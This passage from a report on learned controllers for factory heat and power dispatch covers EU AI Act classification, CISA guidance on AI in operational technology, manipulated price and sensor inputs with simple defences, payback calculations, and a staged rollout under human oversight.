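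SRD Rechtsanwälte points out in *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* that the consequences of a malfunction can also make a system a safety component. A site whose CHP plant also heats a hospital would therefore need to check more carefully whether its system is one. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, human involvement does not change the classification, so having a person approve each action would not settle the question.

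The EU AI Act's rules for listed high-risk uses now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). The amending law took effect on 27 July 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). Rules for AI in regulated products follow in 2028. According to McCann FitzGerald, private operators can keep using systems in operation before December 2027 without meeting the new duties, unless the design changes significantly. It may be unclear whether retraining a controller for a new heat pump counts as a significant change.

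The European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* were open for comment until 23 July 2026, and the Commission does not appear to have adopted a final version yet. Even the final version will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### Government guidance on AI in industrial control

The most detailed government advice is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), published by the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, with agencies from Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Operational technology means the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment. The guidance is voluntary and is written for operators of critical infrastructure, but most of it applies equally well to a factory.

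CISA asks operators to check whether an established method would meet their needs before choosing a more complex one based on AI. For dispatch, this means considering better rules or MPC before reinforcement learning. The guidance includes a fictional example of generator maintenance in which the operator sets targets in advance, such as 25% less downtime. A factory could set similar targets for cost, supply temperature and equipment starts.

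CISA recommends that operators log a running AI system's inputs and outputs, define safe operating limits and set thresholds at which conventional control takes over. They should also update their emergency procedures to cover the new ways the plant can fail and how to bypass the AI system.

Two of the recommendations are hard to apply to learned dispatch. CISA advises operators to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, because a problem can escalate before anyone notices it. The Darmstadt controller makes 480 decisions a day, too many for anyone to review properly. It would be more realistic for an operator to approve limits on what the controller may do and confirm only unusual actions, such as starting a second CHP unit.

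CISA also prefers designs that send data out of the control network without giving the AI system permanent access back into it. Such designs suit software that only gives advice, but a supervisory controller has to send commands to the plant. Running the trained policy on a computer inside the control network would avoid a permanent connection from a supplier's cloud. This should be practical for a policy as small as the one for the frozen-food factory, which needs very little computing power. Electricity prices would still have to come from outside, and the site would need to check them on arrival.

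### False sensor readings and prices

An attacker who cannot reach the controller might still influence it through its inputs. In the earlier two-hour example, running a CHP unit in the first hour earns €50 because electricity costs €150/MWh. If someone changes the reported price to €30/MWh, the controller switches to the boiler and the site pays €44 for the same heat. The site is €94 worse off in that hour, but every temperature stays within its limits, so neither the safety functions nor a safety layer would react.

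In *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning based Energy Management Systems*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2020) studied a trained controller that manages the energy use of an electric delivery vehicle with a range extender. Small, deliberate changes to the controller's inputs significantly degraded its performance. This is direct evidence that learned energy controllers can share a weakness researchers first found in neural networks that process images. But a vehicle has different dynamics from a heating network, so the size of the effect would not carry over to a factory.

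*Defending Against Adversarial Attacks by Energy Storage Facility* measures an attack's effect and offers a defence, but the attack targeted an electricity demand forecast, not a learned controller. In this 2022 simulation of Texas, a 5% attack on the forecast raised generation costs by up to 17% over a quarter, or about $20 million. With more than 40% wind power, the increase was 23%. The dollar figure implies total costs of only about $120 million for the quarter, far too little for the whole Texas grid, so the percentages are more informative.

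The defence in that study was to invest in energy storage, which can supply power when a false forecast leaves generation too low. A heat store could similarly protect a factory from a brief error, but it would help less if the false data also made the controller empty the store at the wrong time.

Another possible defence is adversarial training, which adds manipulated examples to the training data. Earlier work reviewed in *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?* (2026) found that this makes forecasts more robust but less accurate. The paper also describes the manipulation of price forecasts as little studied, although industrial sites that shift their consumption depend on those forecasts.

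Simple checks on the input data may be more useful at first. A program can compare the day-ahead price with a second source, and check a heat store's temperature against the heat that has flowed in and out. These checks would also catch broken sensors, which are probably a more common problem than attacks. They are just as relevant to MPC, which relies on the same data. Temperature rules that do not use prices are unaffected by false prices but still vulnerable to false temperature readings.

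### What operators and owners need

Researchers often say that operators do not trust neural networks. Stobert and colleagues attribute the small number of real deployments mainly to the difficulty of interpreting them, but they did not ask any operators. Cost, missing sensors and doubts about the savings could be equally important. The evidence for other common requirements is also uneven:

| Requirement | What is documented | What is assumed |
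|---|---|---|
| Understandable behaviour | Researchers expect unfamiliar strategies to reduce acceptance | Explanations would increase acceptance |
| Useful alarms | CISA warns that false alarms distract staff and can cause needless shutdowns | Engineers can set alarms that detect a poor strategy early |
| Manual override | CISA recommends a return to conventional or manual control | Staff keep enough practice to run the plant themselves |
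| Retraining after changes | Lademann and colleagues expect changes in equipment or tariffs to require it | The operator notices a gradual change in time |
| Clear responsibility | CISA asks for defined roles for owners, suppliers and integrators | Contracts settle who pays for lost production |
| Sufficient savings | Researchers describe the simulator work as substantial | The savings exceed the cost of that work |

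SHAP explains single decisions, which meets only part of the first requirement. Lademann and colleagues point out that even a successful agent may run the plant in ways that look wrong to people who know the old rules. An operator who objected to the Darmstadt agent's constant use of the active store would have had good reason, because the strategy failed to exploit electricity prices. Unfamiliar behaviour is therefore worth investigating before attributing an operator's objection to a lack of trust.

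Staff also need to remain able to run the plant without the controller. CISA warns that people who rely heavily on AI can lose manual skills, and recommends training them to check the AI's output against other sensors. Running the plant under the old rules at scheduled times would give staff practice and provide fresh data for comparing those rules with the new controller.

Responsibility is harder to assign when several companies are involved. If a heat shortage stops production, the cause might be a faulty sensor, an error in the supplier's simulator or a temperature limit the factory set too low. CISA recommends that buyers require suppliers to disclose any sign that the AI can take inappropriate actions, and that the operator keep control of whether AI features are on or off. It also states that humans are ultimately responsible for functional safety.

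The financial case depends on costs that the studies do not report. If $C$ is the one-time cost of the simulator, training and installation, $S$ the yearly saving and $m$ the yearly cost of maintenance and retraining, the payback time in years is

$$T=\frac{C}{S-m}$$

Suppose $C$ is €250,000 and $m$ is €60,000. With the frozen-food factory's simulated annual saving of €320,000, payback takes about one year. In the metal-industry cooling study, second-year savings were 54% of first-year savings. If the factory's real saving is 54% of the simulated one, payback takes about 2.2 years. A smaller site might never recover the cost, because with the same 6.9% saving it would need an annual energy bill of about €870,000 just to cover maintenance.

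The saving in this formula should include only what learning saves beyond the best simpler method. If better rules could save €250,000 a year at the frozen-food factory, learning would add only €70,000. Maintenance would reduce that to €10,000 a year, so payback would take 25 years.

### A staged route to full control

An operator can limit both the financial and the technical risk by giving the controller more authority in steps. CISA recommends a similar order for testing: first on dedicated test systems, then on more realistic equipment outside production, and only then on the live plant. The four stages below extend this order and include the advisory mode that Franzoso and colleagues suggest, but they are not a requirement of any standard:

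| Stage | What the controller does | Evidence it provides | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay on past data | Proposes actions for recorded conditions | Forbidden proposals, reactions to missing data | No response from the plant |
| Advice to operators | Recommends settings on the live plant | How often staff agree, and why they refuse | Staff may follow only the easy advice |
| Limited authority | Changes a few settings within narrow limits | Real plant response, errors in the simulator | Little information about the full strategy |
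| Full supervisory control | Chooses units and set points, with fallback | Cost, supply, wear and fallbacks over the seasons | Rare failures |

Replaying past records through a new controller takes little effort and can reveal basic faults. Engineers can freeze a sensor reading or remove an hour of prices from the records and see what the controller proposes. But the recorded temperatures result from the old controller's decisions, so engineers still need a simulator to estimate savings.

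Advice works best when decisions are infrequent. The frozen-food factory's agents make 24 decisions a day, few enough for staff to consider each one. With a decision every three minutes, the software would have to combine its recommendations into a plan for the next few hours. Recording why staff refuse each recommendation can reveal limits that nobody had written down. But comparing costs when advice was accepted with costs when it was refused would be misleading, because staff may refuse most often in difficult conditions.

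Under limited authority, the controller could, for example, make small changes to a CHP unit's start temperature during staffed hours. Its actions affect the plant for the first time at this stage, so engineers can compare the real response with the simulated one. At Darmstadt, such a stage might have revealed the low supply temperature before the agent controlled the whole network.

Full control then needs the kind of alternating trial described for a factory, long enough to cover different seasons. Even a long trial says little about rare failures. If failures occur at random at a constant rate $r$ per day, the probability of seeing none in $n$ days is $e^{-rn}$. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit on the rate:

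$$r_{\max}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

After 90 days without a heat shortage, the true rate could still be as high as one every 30 days. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one a year, the operator would need three years without a shortage. Near misses happen more often, so they provide information sooner. They include fallbacks, protective shutdowns and hours when the supply temperature is within 2 °C of its limit.

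The operator could repeat these stages after later changes, such as installing a heat pump or signing a new electricity contract, by retraining the controller, returning it to replay and advancing it again as the results allow. Even a new contract can matter, since the frozen-food agents' costs were more than 30% above the optimum when electricity became cheap relative to gas. Testing the new prices in replay would cost far less than incurring such a loss in operation.
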